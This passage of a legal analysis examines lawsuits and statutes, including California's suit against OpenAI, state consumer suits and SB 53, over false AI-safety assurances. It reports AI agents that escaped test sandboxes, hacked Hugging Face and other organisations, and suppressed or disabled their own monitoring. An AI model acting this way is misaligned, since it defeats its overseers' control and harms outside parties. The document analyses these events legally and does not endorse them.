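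California says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs, and under the UCL the state doesn't have to choose between the two. OpenAI wasn't overseeing the test constantly if it missed them, or keeping strict control if it ignored them. The difference would matter to an investor who had to prove scienter, and it could affect the size of the penalty.

The assurance about sandboxes is probably the easiest to refute if OpenAI put it in absolute terms, such as "our models cannot break out", because one escape disproves it. But if OpenAI wrote that it "designs its sandboxes to contain" its models, the escape shows only that the design failed. In an August report, OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Because the escape is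 not in dispute, the argument will be about what OpenAI had promised.

California's allegation about monitoring is stronger than a complaint that the monitoring wasn't "robust", because the court can compare it with the Preparedness Framework, much as the Baker panel's report provided a point of comparison in the BP case. California also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An agent that can switch off its own monitor is a serious problem for any company that has advertised robust monitoring, although this evidence is available only because OpenAI published it.

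The claim about missing safeguards is weaker than it looks. Testers commonly remove a model's refusals before measuring its abilities, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss hacking reveals little about how well the underlying model can hack. OpenAI could say that careful developers do this, and that no informed reader would have understood "throughout development" to mean that every experimental model keeps every safeguard. California's best reply is that a company that removes a model's safeguards has to be more careful about where it runs the model. That is a good argument that the practice was unfair, but it doesn't show that anyone was misled.

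### Twenty-seven incidents or more than 80

The gap between 27 and 80 incidents could support a claim based on a half-truth. If OpenAI published 27 in a way that suggested the list was complete, readers would have thought the problem was about a third of its real size. If OpenAI described them as examples, or said it was still reviewing others, the list probably misled nobody.

The two numbers may measure different things. A developer might publish only the cases in which an agent reached someone else's computer but give investigators every case in which an agent left its sandbox. The phrase "lost control" comes from the complaint, and nobody has published the words OpenAI used when it gave the attorney general's office the larger number. A court would want to see both lists, with dates and definitions, before deciding that one contradicts the other.

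Xinhua also reports that OpenAI said the July incident did not affect customer data, a statement California may not be challenging. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI seems to have meant its own customers and Hugging Face meant its own. But someone who read only OpenAI's statement might conclude that the agents had not accessed anyone's data, and a complaint on that ground would be fair under a net-impression test.

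Headwaters Wire also reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25 and ended the pause on October 1. A six-day pause would make the announcement literally true, so whether it misled anyone would depend on whether it implied a longer pause or a condition OpenAI had to meet before resuming.

### The dispute over the subpoena

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI 47 days later. The complaint alleges that the company responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

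OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. Companies often object that a subpoena is too broad or covers privileged material, and 47 days is not long to search a large company's records. California could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena. Instead it sued, which lets it use ordinary discovery to demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

This dispute adds little directly to the deception claim, because withholding documents from an investigator doesn't deceive consumers. It helps explain why the complaint makes its factual allegations on "information and belief", which means the lawyers think they are true but lack firsthand knowledge. It also makes it harder for OpenAI to cite its own openness, since a company that calls its response to an incident "transparent" has made another claim that can be checked.

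### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI has so far responded mainly through a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri. Smalley reports that the company says it has taken several steps since July: publishing a technical report, commissioning and publishing an independent one, notifying the organizations its agents had affected, strengthening safeguards across its research systems, and creating a framework for disclosing further incidents.

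These steps may persuade a judge that OpenAI doesn't need a strict injunction, and they may reduce a penalty, but they don't show that what OpenAI told the public before July was true. OpenAI also argues that California has singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified. That doesn't show its statements were true either, and pointing to others who did the same thing usually isn't a defense. The argument could even hurt OpenAI, because a company that knew the whole industry struggled to control its agents had less reason to promise strict control of its own.

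OpenAI has better arguments available. It can say that "robust" and "appropriate" are puffery, or that California has paraphrased its statements into promises it never made. It can also argue that the assurances were not material, since hardly anyone subscribes to ChatGPT because of how the company isolates its research models. This argument is fairly convincing for someone who uses the chatbot to plan dinners. It is much less convincing for a bank that gives OpenAI's agents access to its computers, because the bank would want to know whether the company can control those agents in its own laboratory. (Free speech and federal preemption are separate defenses.)

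No court has ruled on any of this, and OpenAI does not appear to have filed a formal response. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint.

### Whether California relies on SB 53

The complaint's caption cites the UCL and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. Boone, Smalley and Xinhua don't mention SB 53 in their accounts of the suit either. California also seeks penalties under the UCL rather than the much larger ones available under SB 53.

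California might use SB 53 indirectly, by arguing under the UCL's unlawful prong that OpenAI violated SB 53. The allegation about the Preparedness Framework would fit, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But Bonta had good reasons to start with the UCL. It covers any misleading statement to the public, whereas SB 53's ban is limited to certain subjects and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Courts have also been interpreting the UCL for decades, and nobody has yet litigated SB 53.

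California's main goal is probably a court order. It has asked the judge to stop the alleged practices and make OpenAI end the nuisance, which could mean court supervision of how the company tests its models. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any statement, so California could get an order to end the nuisance even if every assurance were true. Hugging Face would get little from the UCL claim because restitution returns money that people lost to the defendant through the unlawful practice, and Hugging Face's losses came from dealing with an attack.

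### Florida's two theories of misrepresentation

Florida sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally on June 1, 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the complaint runs more than 80 pages and has ten counts, most of which concern the product's design or effects. Two mainly concern OpenAI's statements. According to Open Class Actions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, Count III alleges deceptive practices under the state's consumer statute, and Count IX alleges fraudulent misrepresentation in OpenAI's safety claims.

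Florida's suit challenges OpenAI's public assurances to users that ChatGPT was safe. The state says they were false because the product encourages self-harm and violence. Fortune (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI played down dangerous errors. OpenAI did not immediately comment on the suit.

The two counts require different evidence. For Count III, Florida has to show that the assurances were likely to mislead a reasonable user. To get penalties, it must also show that OpenAI knew or should have known this. Count IX is a common-law fraud claim, which normally requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false and meant people to act on it, and that someone relied on it and was harmed as a result. For this count, Florida must also describe the circumstances of the alleged fraud in detail. It is unclear whose reliance would count, because the plaintiff is the state, which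 was never itself persuaded to use ChatGPT.

The Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements but makes the other allegations on information and belief. Most plaintiffs in these cases start in the same position. Altman's interviews are public, but only documents or witnesses from inside OpenAI can show what he had been told before he gave them.

Naming Altman as a defendant makes his own statements more important. Under Florida's consumer statute, an executive can be personally liable if he took part in the deceptive practice or had some control over it. A chief executive who tells an interviewer that the product is safe has plainly taken part in that claim. He could still argue that "safe" is too vague to be a factual claim. Florida would have a better case if it could point to a more specific statement, such as that ChatGPT always directs suicidal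 users to a crisis line, and to tests showing that it often didn't.

### The eight suits filed in October

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Tech Policy Press reported that month that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Boone, the states say the chatbot hurt children, gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others.

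An assurance about children is harder to dismiss as puffery than one about AI in general. Parents can't watch every conversation, so they have to take the company's word for what the chatbot will tell a 13-year-old. A court would also judge the assurance by how an ordinary parent would understand it. If OpenAI said ChatGPT was suitable for teenagers, a parent would reasonably assume the company had tested it on the kinds of things troubled teenagers say.

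The states also allege that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on teenagers and vulnerable people. This theory treats the chatbot's own messages as the deception, rather than OpenAI's statements about safety. It would be much harder to prove than a claim about a misleading sentence on a help page for parents, because every reader sees the same sentence, while the chatbot says something different in each of millions of conversations.

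OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, according to Tech Policy Press. This is also a safety claim, and the West Virginia court let Massey's shareholders sue over a similar boast. If a rival's chatbot did better in a fair test of how chatbots treat teenagers, the states could add this claim to their list of misleading statements.

### How courts count violations

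A single $2,500 penalty is trivial for OpenAI, so the size of any judgment will depend on what the judge counts as a violation, a term the UCL doesn't define. California's case against Johnson & Johnson, which also concerned false assurances about safety, shows how large the total can become.

Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon sold pelvic mesh, an implant for incontinence and related conditions. After a trial without a jury, a San Diego judge found in 2020 that the company's instructions for doctors and brochures for patients had left out or played down serious risks that it knew about, including chronic pain. He counted 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of California's False Advertising Law, which has its own maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. He set the penalty at half the maximum, $1,250 for each of the 275,195 violations, for a total of $343,993,750.

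An appeals court reduced the total to $302,037,500 in 2022. It removed $41,956,250 in penalties (33,565 violations at $1,250 each) for conversations, because no one had shown what the company's representatives said in them. It left the penalties for written materials in place, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. Unlike most sales calls to hospitals, a developer's blog posts and system cards leave an exact record of what it claimed.

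Other California courts have counted violations differently. In a 1979 case about newspaper advertising, an appeals court held that a misleading advertisement is at least one violation, plus another for each person who read or responded to it. In a case against the online retailer Overstock over misleading price comparisons, the judge counted days instead, and the penalty came to about $6.8 million.

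The table applies some of these methods to *People v. OpenAI*, assuming the judge imposes the full $2,500 on each of the two defendants. The number of hostile actions the agents took comes from Headwaters Wire, but the figures for days and readers are invented.

| What the judge counts | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| Days that a misleading assurance stayed online | 300 (assumed) | $1.5 million |
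| Actions the agents took against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |
| People who read a misleading assurance | 1 million (assumed) | $5 billion |

For a misleading statement, counting violations by day or by reader makes the most sense. Counting losses of control and hostile actions is more appropriate if the judge finds that the tests themselves were unfair or unlawful. A judge who counts readers would also have to decide whether to include those outside California. The Johnson & Johnson judge counted communications in California, but OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so Bonta might argue that an assurance it published there violates the UCL even when someone in Ohio reads it.

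A judge is very unlikely to impose anything like $5 billion. The UCL requires judges to consider how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was willful and what the defendant can afford, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines sets an outer limit. The caption also doesn't cite the False Advertising Law, so Bonta can't count the same statement under two statutes unless he adds that claim. Even so, the table shows why lawyers in these cases argue so hard about web traffic. At the Johnson & Johnson rate, a misleading post read by 100,000 people would cost a single defendant $125 million.

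## When users, competitors and advocacy groups can sue

An attorney general can sue a developer over a false safety claim even if nobody believed it, but private plaintiffs who say a claim misled them usually have to show that they believed it, acted on it and lost something as a result. Many chatbot users would struggle to show this, because they have never paid for a chatbot or read a system card.

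### Lost money and reliance

Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) on behalf of the general public, even if they had never dealt with the company. Voters ended this with Proposition 64, after complaints that lawyers were using the law to pressure small businesses into settlements. A private plaintiff must now have "lost money or property as a result of" the unfair practice.

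The leading case on what counts as losing money is *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011). Kwikset labeled its door locks "Made in U.S.A.", although some contained screws or pins made in Taiwan and others had parts assembled in Mexico. An appeals court held that the buyers had lost no money because they didn't allege that the locks were defective or overpriced. The California Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that people who would not have bought a product without the false label have paid more than it was worth to them, and that the difference counts as lost money even if it is trifling.

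Suppose a parent pays $20 a month for a chatbot because the developer advertises that child psychologists tested it. If none did, and an untested chatbot is worth only $12 a month to her, she has lost $8 a month. She can sue even if the chatbot never says anything harmful to her child. Werdegar also recognized that buyers can care about how a company made a product even when the process doesn't affect how it works, as with kosher meat or conflict-free diamonds. A claim that outside experts tested a model is similar.

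This reasoning doesn't help people who use a chatbot for free, because they have paid nothing. In 2011, a federal court in California dismissed Facebook users' UCL claims over privacy, partly because Facebook was free, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2014. Some judges have since accepted that personal data can count as property, so a free user might argue that she gave up property by handing over her conversations. Lawyers would still much prefer a subscriber as the plaintiff.

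The plaintiff must also have relied on the claim. The claim doesn't have to be the only or decisive reason for the purchase, but a subscriber who never saw a system card generally can't sue over a sentence in it. The California Supreme Court relaxed this rule somewhat in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009). Smokers who had seen a long advertising campaign did not have to identify particular advertisements, and in a class action only the named plaintiffs had to show reliance. This might help subscribers if a developer had called its chatbot safe for years in advertisements and interviews, but it would help much less if the claim appeared in a document published once, for one model.

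Whether a customer can sue also depends on when it signed its contract. In September 2026, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards in place. California alleges that the pause lasted six days. If OpenAI resumed without those safeguards, a company that signed a contract in the meantime because of the statement might have a claim, but one that signed in August, before the statement, would not.

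Hugging Face presumably lost money because of the July attack, but not because it relied on OpenAI's assurances. It could perhaps sue under the UCL over the conduct itself. It would then have to prove that the conduct caused its loss, but not that it relied on anything.

Even a successful UCL suit may not be worth much to one person. The UCL lets private plaintiffs get an injunction and restitution but not damages or civil penalties, as Evans noted in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* (2023). The parent in the example could recover at most $240 for a year's subscription. A class of a million parents who each lost $96 would have a $96 million claim, but OpenAI's consumer terms have required most American users to arbitrate disputes one at a time. California courts won't enforce a contract that leaves a consumer no forum in which to seek an injunction to protect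 the public, so the arbitration clause weakens claims for money more than claims for an injunction.

### Suits by injured users and their families

People injured by a chatbot, and the families of those who have died, usually want damages, so they rely mainly on negligence and product liability. They also sue over false safety assurances or use them as evidence of what the company knew.

A false assurance of safety is sometimes enough by itself to make a seller liable. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), the California Supreme Court considered a golf training device whose packaging said "Completely safe ball will not hit player". The ball hit a 13-year-old boy in the head and caused brain damage. The court held that the statement was factual, not puffery, and that the sellers were liable even if they had believed it. The boy could recover although his mother had bought the device. Because the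 rule covers physical harm and doesn't require a purchase, a child physically harmed by using a free chatbot could also rely on it.

The rule covers only products, and chatbot makers argue that they provide a service or publish speech. The injured person must also have relied on the statement, which is easier to show for a statement on a box than for one in a blog post. Developers rarely make claims as absolute as "completely safe for teenagers", but a company that advertised its chatbot that way would be in much the same position as the golf company.

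The best-known ruling so far came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the suit proceed, including claims for negligence, product liability and violation of Florida's deceptive practices statute. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. The deception claim relied partly on chatbots that presented themselves as real people or as a therapist, so the ruling is less useful as a guide to liability for the company's own assurances. Garcia also alleged that her son had paid the $9.99 monthly subscription out of his snack money, which is the kind of loss a UCL plaintiff would need. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether anyone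 had been deceived.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death. Most of their claims concern the product's design and missing warnings, but they also sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), alleging that OpenAI had promoted safety features it knew often failed. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

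The Raines found the conversations only after Adam's death. To win their claims about OpenAI's assurances, they would probably have to show that they let him use ChatGPT, or that he trusted it, because of something the company had said. They don't have to show this for their claims about ChatGPT's design.

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, again combining consumer protection claims with negligence and product liability. No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot maker's safety assurances to its users were false.

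### The nonprofits' suit to halt frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new frontier models. The nonprofits are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

The advocacy groups mostly rely on what the companies' executives have said about the dangers of AI, and they think the executives are right. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning, in an amended prospectus, that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the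 entire insurance industry to cover. The groups call the companies "frank" about the danger, which would complicate any deception claim they later wanted to add.

The warnings are useful evidence that the companies foresaw serious harm, but weaker evidence that any one company's conduct is unlawful. Amodei's 25% estimate covers the future of AI, including what other companies and governments do. If stopping Anthropic alone would reduce the risk only from 25% to 24%, a judge might doubt that an order against it would accomplish much. The groups have partly addressed this problem by suing five companies together. Doing so also weakens an argument OpenAI made against Florida's suit, that safety rules should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

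The complaint also lists past incidents. Besides the Hugging Face attack, the groups allege that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are probably more useful in court than the predictions, since a judge doesn't have to decide whether AI will end the world to order a company to stop doing something it has done before.

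#### The legal theory

According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups call five practices unlawful:

- having AI systems recursively improve themselves;
- building superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches people at most mental tasks);
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
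- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers could lose control of.

The fourth is the easiest to connect to an existing law because hacking is a crime, but it is unclear whether a developer commits that crime when its agent hacks without instructions. No California statute bans developing artificial general intelligence, so the groups seem to rely on public nuisance, which they also allege, and on the UCL's ban on unfair practices to challenge it. California normally lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it injured them in a special way. The companies will probably argue that the groups are using the UCL to get around this requirement.

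#### Whether the groups have standing

The advocacy groups don't have to show that they relied on a false statement, because their case isn't mainly about false statements. But Proposition 64 requires each plaintiff to have lost money or property. A membership organization can't rely on its members' losses, and it can't sue simply because AI might kill everyone. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that each company's models could cause.

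The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in the *Aetna* case. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, objected to a policy under which the insurer Aetna could drop doctors who referred too many patients outside its network. The association's general counsel estimated that staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, writing a guide for doctors, helping those affected and asking regulators to act. The court held that this can count as lost money, even for salaried staff, because the association could have used their time for something else. The organization must already have been pursuing a genuine mission, and the practice must have threatened that mission. The cost of the lawsuit, or of preparing for it, doesn't count.

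Public Citizen should find this easier than the Alliance for Secure AI because it works on many subjects and might be able to name a project, such as one on drug prices, that it delayed to respond to rogue agents. The Alliance exists to warn people about AI, so it would probably have spent the time on AI anyway. Both groups would need separate records for each company, because hours spent responding to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face don't show that Meta harmed them.

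The companies can also cite *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, in which the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that a group can't "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against the defendant's actions. That decision concerned federal courts, but Proposition 64 borrowed "injury in fact" from federal law, so the companies could argue that California should now follow the narrower federal rule. A trial judge would most likely still apply *Aetna*, since only the California Supreme Court can overrule it.

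#### What the companies have said

Meta declined to comment to Reuters, and the other companies did not immediately respond. None of them appears to have filed an answer in court yet.

Even if the groups have standing, the judge can refuse what they ask for. California courts sometimes decline to use the UCL to decide complicated questions of economic policy that they think belong to legislators or regulators, and whether to halt frontier AI is a very large question of that kind. A narrower order, such as one barring tests of hacking agents on internet-connected systems, seems much more likely than a halt. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October also want an order limiting self-improving models, and they don't have the same problem with standing.

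The companies face a separate suit that accuses four developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. So they might tell the judge in San Francisco that they can't agree among themselves to do what the nonprofits want without legal risk. That seems a fair objection to a voluntary agreement, but it is a weaker one to a court order.

### Competitors and the Lanham Act

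A developer that loses customers because of a rival's false claim can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising. Consumers can't sue under it. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the plaintiff must have suffered an injury to its sales or reputation directly caused by the deception. The competitor doesn't have to have believed the claim itself, because its case is that the claim drew customers away.

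The claim must appear in "commercial advertising or promotion". A launch post or sales page should qualify, while testimony to Congress probably wouldn't. A system card is harder to classify, because it reads like a technical report but corporate buyers use it to choose a model.

A competitor generally has to prove that a claim is false, whereas the FTC only has to show that the company lacked good evidence for it. But if a company advertises that tests prove its claim, a competitor can win by showing that they don't. Suppose a developer writes "independent tests show that our model resists 99% of attacks", but the testers tried only attacks written in English. A rival could argue that those tests don't support the claim, without working out the true rate. Challenges of this kind are probably the most promising Lanham Act cases over AI safety, because developers cite test results so often.

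Lost sales are harder to prove. A bank may choose Claude over ChatGPT because of price, speed or coding ability, and it could also have chosen one of several other models. Courts are more willing to presume harm when an advertisement names the competitor. Anthropic named no competitor when it gave its opinion that Opus 4.5 was the best-aligned frontier model. If a competitor wins, the court can order the advertiser to stop, make it give up its profits, and award up to three times the competitor's actual damages.

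### The advertising industry's own review body

Competitors can also complain to the National Advertising Division (NAD), which the American advertising industry set up to review national advertising. A complaint is cheaper and faster than a lawsuit, and the advertiser has to produce evidence for its claim, as it would before the FTC. The NAD can recommend changes but can't order them. If a company refuses to take part or to comply, the NAD can refer it to the FTC.

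The National Advertising Division (NAD) has reviewed AI claims by at least two large companies. In April 2025, it recommended that Apple stop or change its claim that Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, was "available now", because some features had not been released when the iPhone 16 went on sale. In June 2025, it examined Microsoft's claim that up to 75% of users said its Copilot assistant had made them more productive. The NAD found that Microsoft's study showed only that people felt more productive. Both companies disagreed with parts of the decisions but agreed to follow the recommendations.

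Neither case was about safety, but developers could make the same mistakes. A company might describe a safeguard it plans to add as if customers already had it, or cite a survey in which users say they feel safe as evidence that the product is safe.

### Why rivals haven't sued each other

No frontier developer appears to have sued another under the Lanham Act over claims about a model's safety, and the NAD doesn't appear to have decided such a case. Developers' lack of expertise doesn't explain this, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, including weaknesses.

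The main reason may be that a developer that sued would have to disclose its own records. If OpenAI challenged Anthropic's claim to have the strongest safeguards, Anthropic would ask for OpenAI's test results and incident reports, and could file a counterclaim over OpenAI's assurances. Both companies have disclosed that their models broke into other organizations' systems, so a trial comparing their safety could easily lead customers to conclude that neither is safe.

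Competitors also gain little from bringing a challenge. A company that wins before the National Advertising Division (NAD) isn't allowed to use the decision in its advertising, and criticizing a competitor in public is much cheaper than suing it. When Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads in February 2026 that mocked advertising inside chatbots, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called them "clearly dishonest" in a post on X.

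The first Lanham Act case over AI safety may come from a smaller company that sells only safety products, such as filters that stop chatbots from revealing private data. Buyers of these filters choose largely by comparing how many attacks each one blocks, so a seller could more easily show that it lost a contract because of a rival's false number.

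## How to apply California's SB 53 ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 was written specifically for AI developers and includes a short ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. No court has interpreted the ban yet, so any account of it must start from the enacted text, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025).

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains that the law is meant to have developers design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check what they disclose. The ban is necessary for this to work, because the state would learn little from disclosures that developers could make up without penalty.

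### Which companies the ban covers

A company is a frontier developer under SB 53 if it has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. xAI is therefore large even if it earns little itself, because SpaceX owns it.

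SB 53 bars all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such a statement about whether they have implemented or complied with their frontier AI framework.

However, SB 53 penalizes only large frontier developers. A startup that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing would break the law if it lied about catastrophic risk, but it would owe no penalty under SB 53. A startup whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 would also owe no penalty for a false statement made in December 2026. If it made the same statement on or after January 1, 2027, it could owe up to $1 million.

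The bill originally left a narrower gap. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, its revenue threshold was $100 million until the legislature raised it to answer opponents' concerns.

### Anthropic's models and the 10^26 threshold

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. If so, most of those models are not frontier models under SB 53.

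Anthropic itself is almost certainly still covered, because a company becomes a frontier developer once it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the threshold. But the first part of the ban covers statements about risk from a developer's frontier models. If Anthropic falsely said that a model below the threshold couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon, that part probably wouldn't apply, however capable the model was. A false statement about "all Claude models" would be covered if at least one of them was above the threshold.

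The second part of the ban might reach further, because it covers any statement about compliance with the framework and doesn't mention frontier models. If a developer's framework also applies to its smaller models, and the developer falsely claims to have followed it for one of them, the state could argue that this violates the ban. The developer would reply that the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and defines those risks in terms of frontier models.

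#### How later training counts

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. (Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding it for good answers.) Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations. It then turns the base model into a chatbot with another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, and separately into a coding agent with another 4 × 10^25. The chatbot's total of 9 × 10^25 is below the threshold, but the coding agent's total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above it. A developer that counted only the original run would miss that the coding agent is a frontier model.

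Developers often train a model on answers written by a larger one, and the law does not make clear whether the computing used to produce those answers counts toward the threshold. It is also unclear about companies that modify someone else's model. The count includes the original training run, but the law defines a frontier developer as a company that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. A small company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model is therefore probably not a frontier developer.

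#### Who can change the threshold

The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor measure of its danger if developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. An earlier version of the bill also covered some foundation models below the computing threshold and would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered. The legislature removed both provisions, according to the Assembly analysis.

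California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, which is currently hard to do. Few people outside Anthropic, for example, could check its statement about its own models. The recommendations aren't binding, so the threshold will stay at 10^26 operations until the legislature changes it.

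### Which subjects the ban covers

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
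- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The table applies this definition to some invented statements.

| Statement | Does the ban cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model gives no expert-level help with biological weapons" | Yes | It concerns one of the listed kinds of incident |
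| "We followed our framework before releasing this model" | Yes, if the developer is large | It concerns compliance with the framework |
| "Our agents cannot escape our test environment" | Probably | Evading control is on the list, but the developer could say it was discussing smaller risks |
| "Last month's breach exposed no customer data" | Probably not | It concerns the effects of one small incident |
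| "Our chatbot is safe for teenagers" | No | Harm to separate users doesn't come from a single incident |

A statement can violate the ban even if no catastrophe has happened. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and doesn't seem to have caused close to $1 billion in damage. But an agent that can escape a test and break into one company might also be able to break into a hospital network. A false statement about how well a developer contains its agents could therefore be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

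The definition also affects whether some statements are false. If a developer says that its model poses no catastrophic risk, the state would have to show that a foreseeable and material catastrophic risk existed. Risks from information that is already publicly available in a similar form don't count, so the state couldn't prove the statement false by showing that the model repeats what a microbiology textbook says about a virus. A fall in a company's share price isn't property damage, so a $50 billion drop in the developer's market value would not by itself make an incident a catastrophe.

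### What makes a statement materially false or misleading

SB 53 doesn't define "materially" or specify whose decisions a statement has to affect. The legislature's findings refer to giving the government and the public "timely and accurate information", so a court might ask whether the truth would have changed how an official or an informed citizen judged the risk. For example, a developer might say that outside experts spent 200 hours trying to get weapons instructions from a model. It would hardly matter if they had actually spent 190 hours, but it would matter a great deal if they had spent 20, or if they had succeeded.

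The ban applies to both public and private statements, not just advertising. It could cover an interview, a letter to a customer or testimony to a legislature. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries, normally every three months, of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, and the ban could cover those too. The state doesn't have to show that anyone believed the statement, relied on it or lost money.

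A developer can also violate the ban with a half-truth. Suppose a large developer runs two tests of whether its model can evade monitoring, and the model fails in the first but succeeds in the second. If the developer publishes the first result and redacts the second as a security secret, readers will think the monitoring works. The law allows redactions for security, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one.

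Silence alone doesn't violate the ban, although a large developer must still publish its framework and summaries of its risk assessments.

### When good faith protects a developer

The ban doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was also reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer says that nobody can copy its model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model works) without two people's approval. The head of security believes this, but a software update removed the second approval months ago and no one has checked since. The developer made the statement in good faith, but a judge might well decide that it wasn't reasonable.

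In effect, SB 53 punishes careless false statements as well as deliberate ones. It is stricter than Rule 10b-5, which requires investors to prove scienter, but more lenient than the fraudulent prong of California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which makes no exception for reasonable mistakes.

California courts usually expect a party that relies on an exception to prove that it applies. If they apply that rule here, the developer would have to produce the tests and internal messages behind its statement. A developer that recorded its reasons when it made the statement would be in a much better position than one that had to reconstruct them two years later.

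When researchers disagree about how to test for a risk, a developer that describes its test and the test's limits can probably defend its statement about the risk as reasonable, even if later research shows that the test was poor.

### How a framework creates statements that can become false

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. In the framework, it must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it uses outside evaluators. Much of the framework will be statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk.

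Suppose that in January a company publishes a framework on its website stating, truthfully, that staff monitor all internal use of frontier models. In June, the company turns off monitoring on one group of computers because it slows down research. The statement is still on the website but is now false. The company might argue that it made the statement in January, when it was true. The state would answer that a company keeps making a statement as long as the statement stays on its website.

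The state might not need to win that argument, because failing to comply with the framework is a separate violation with the same maximum penalty. This is a large change from the ordinary law of promises, because a large developer can owe a penalty for breaking a commitment in its framework even if it intended to keep that commitment when it published the framework.

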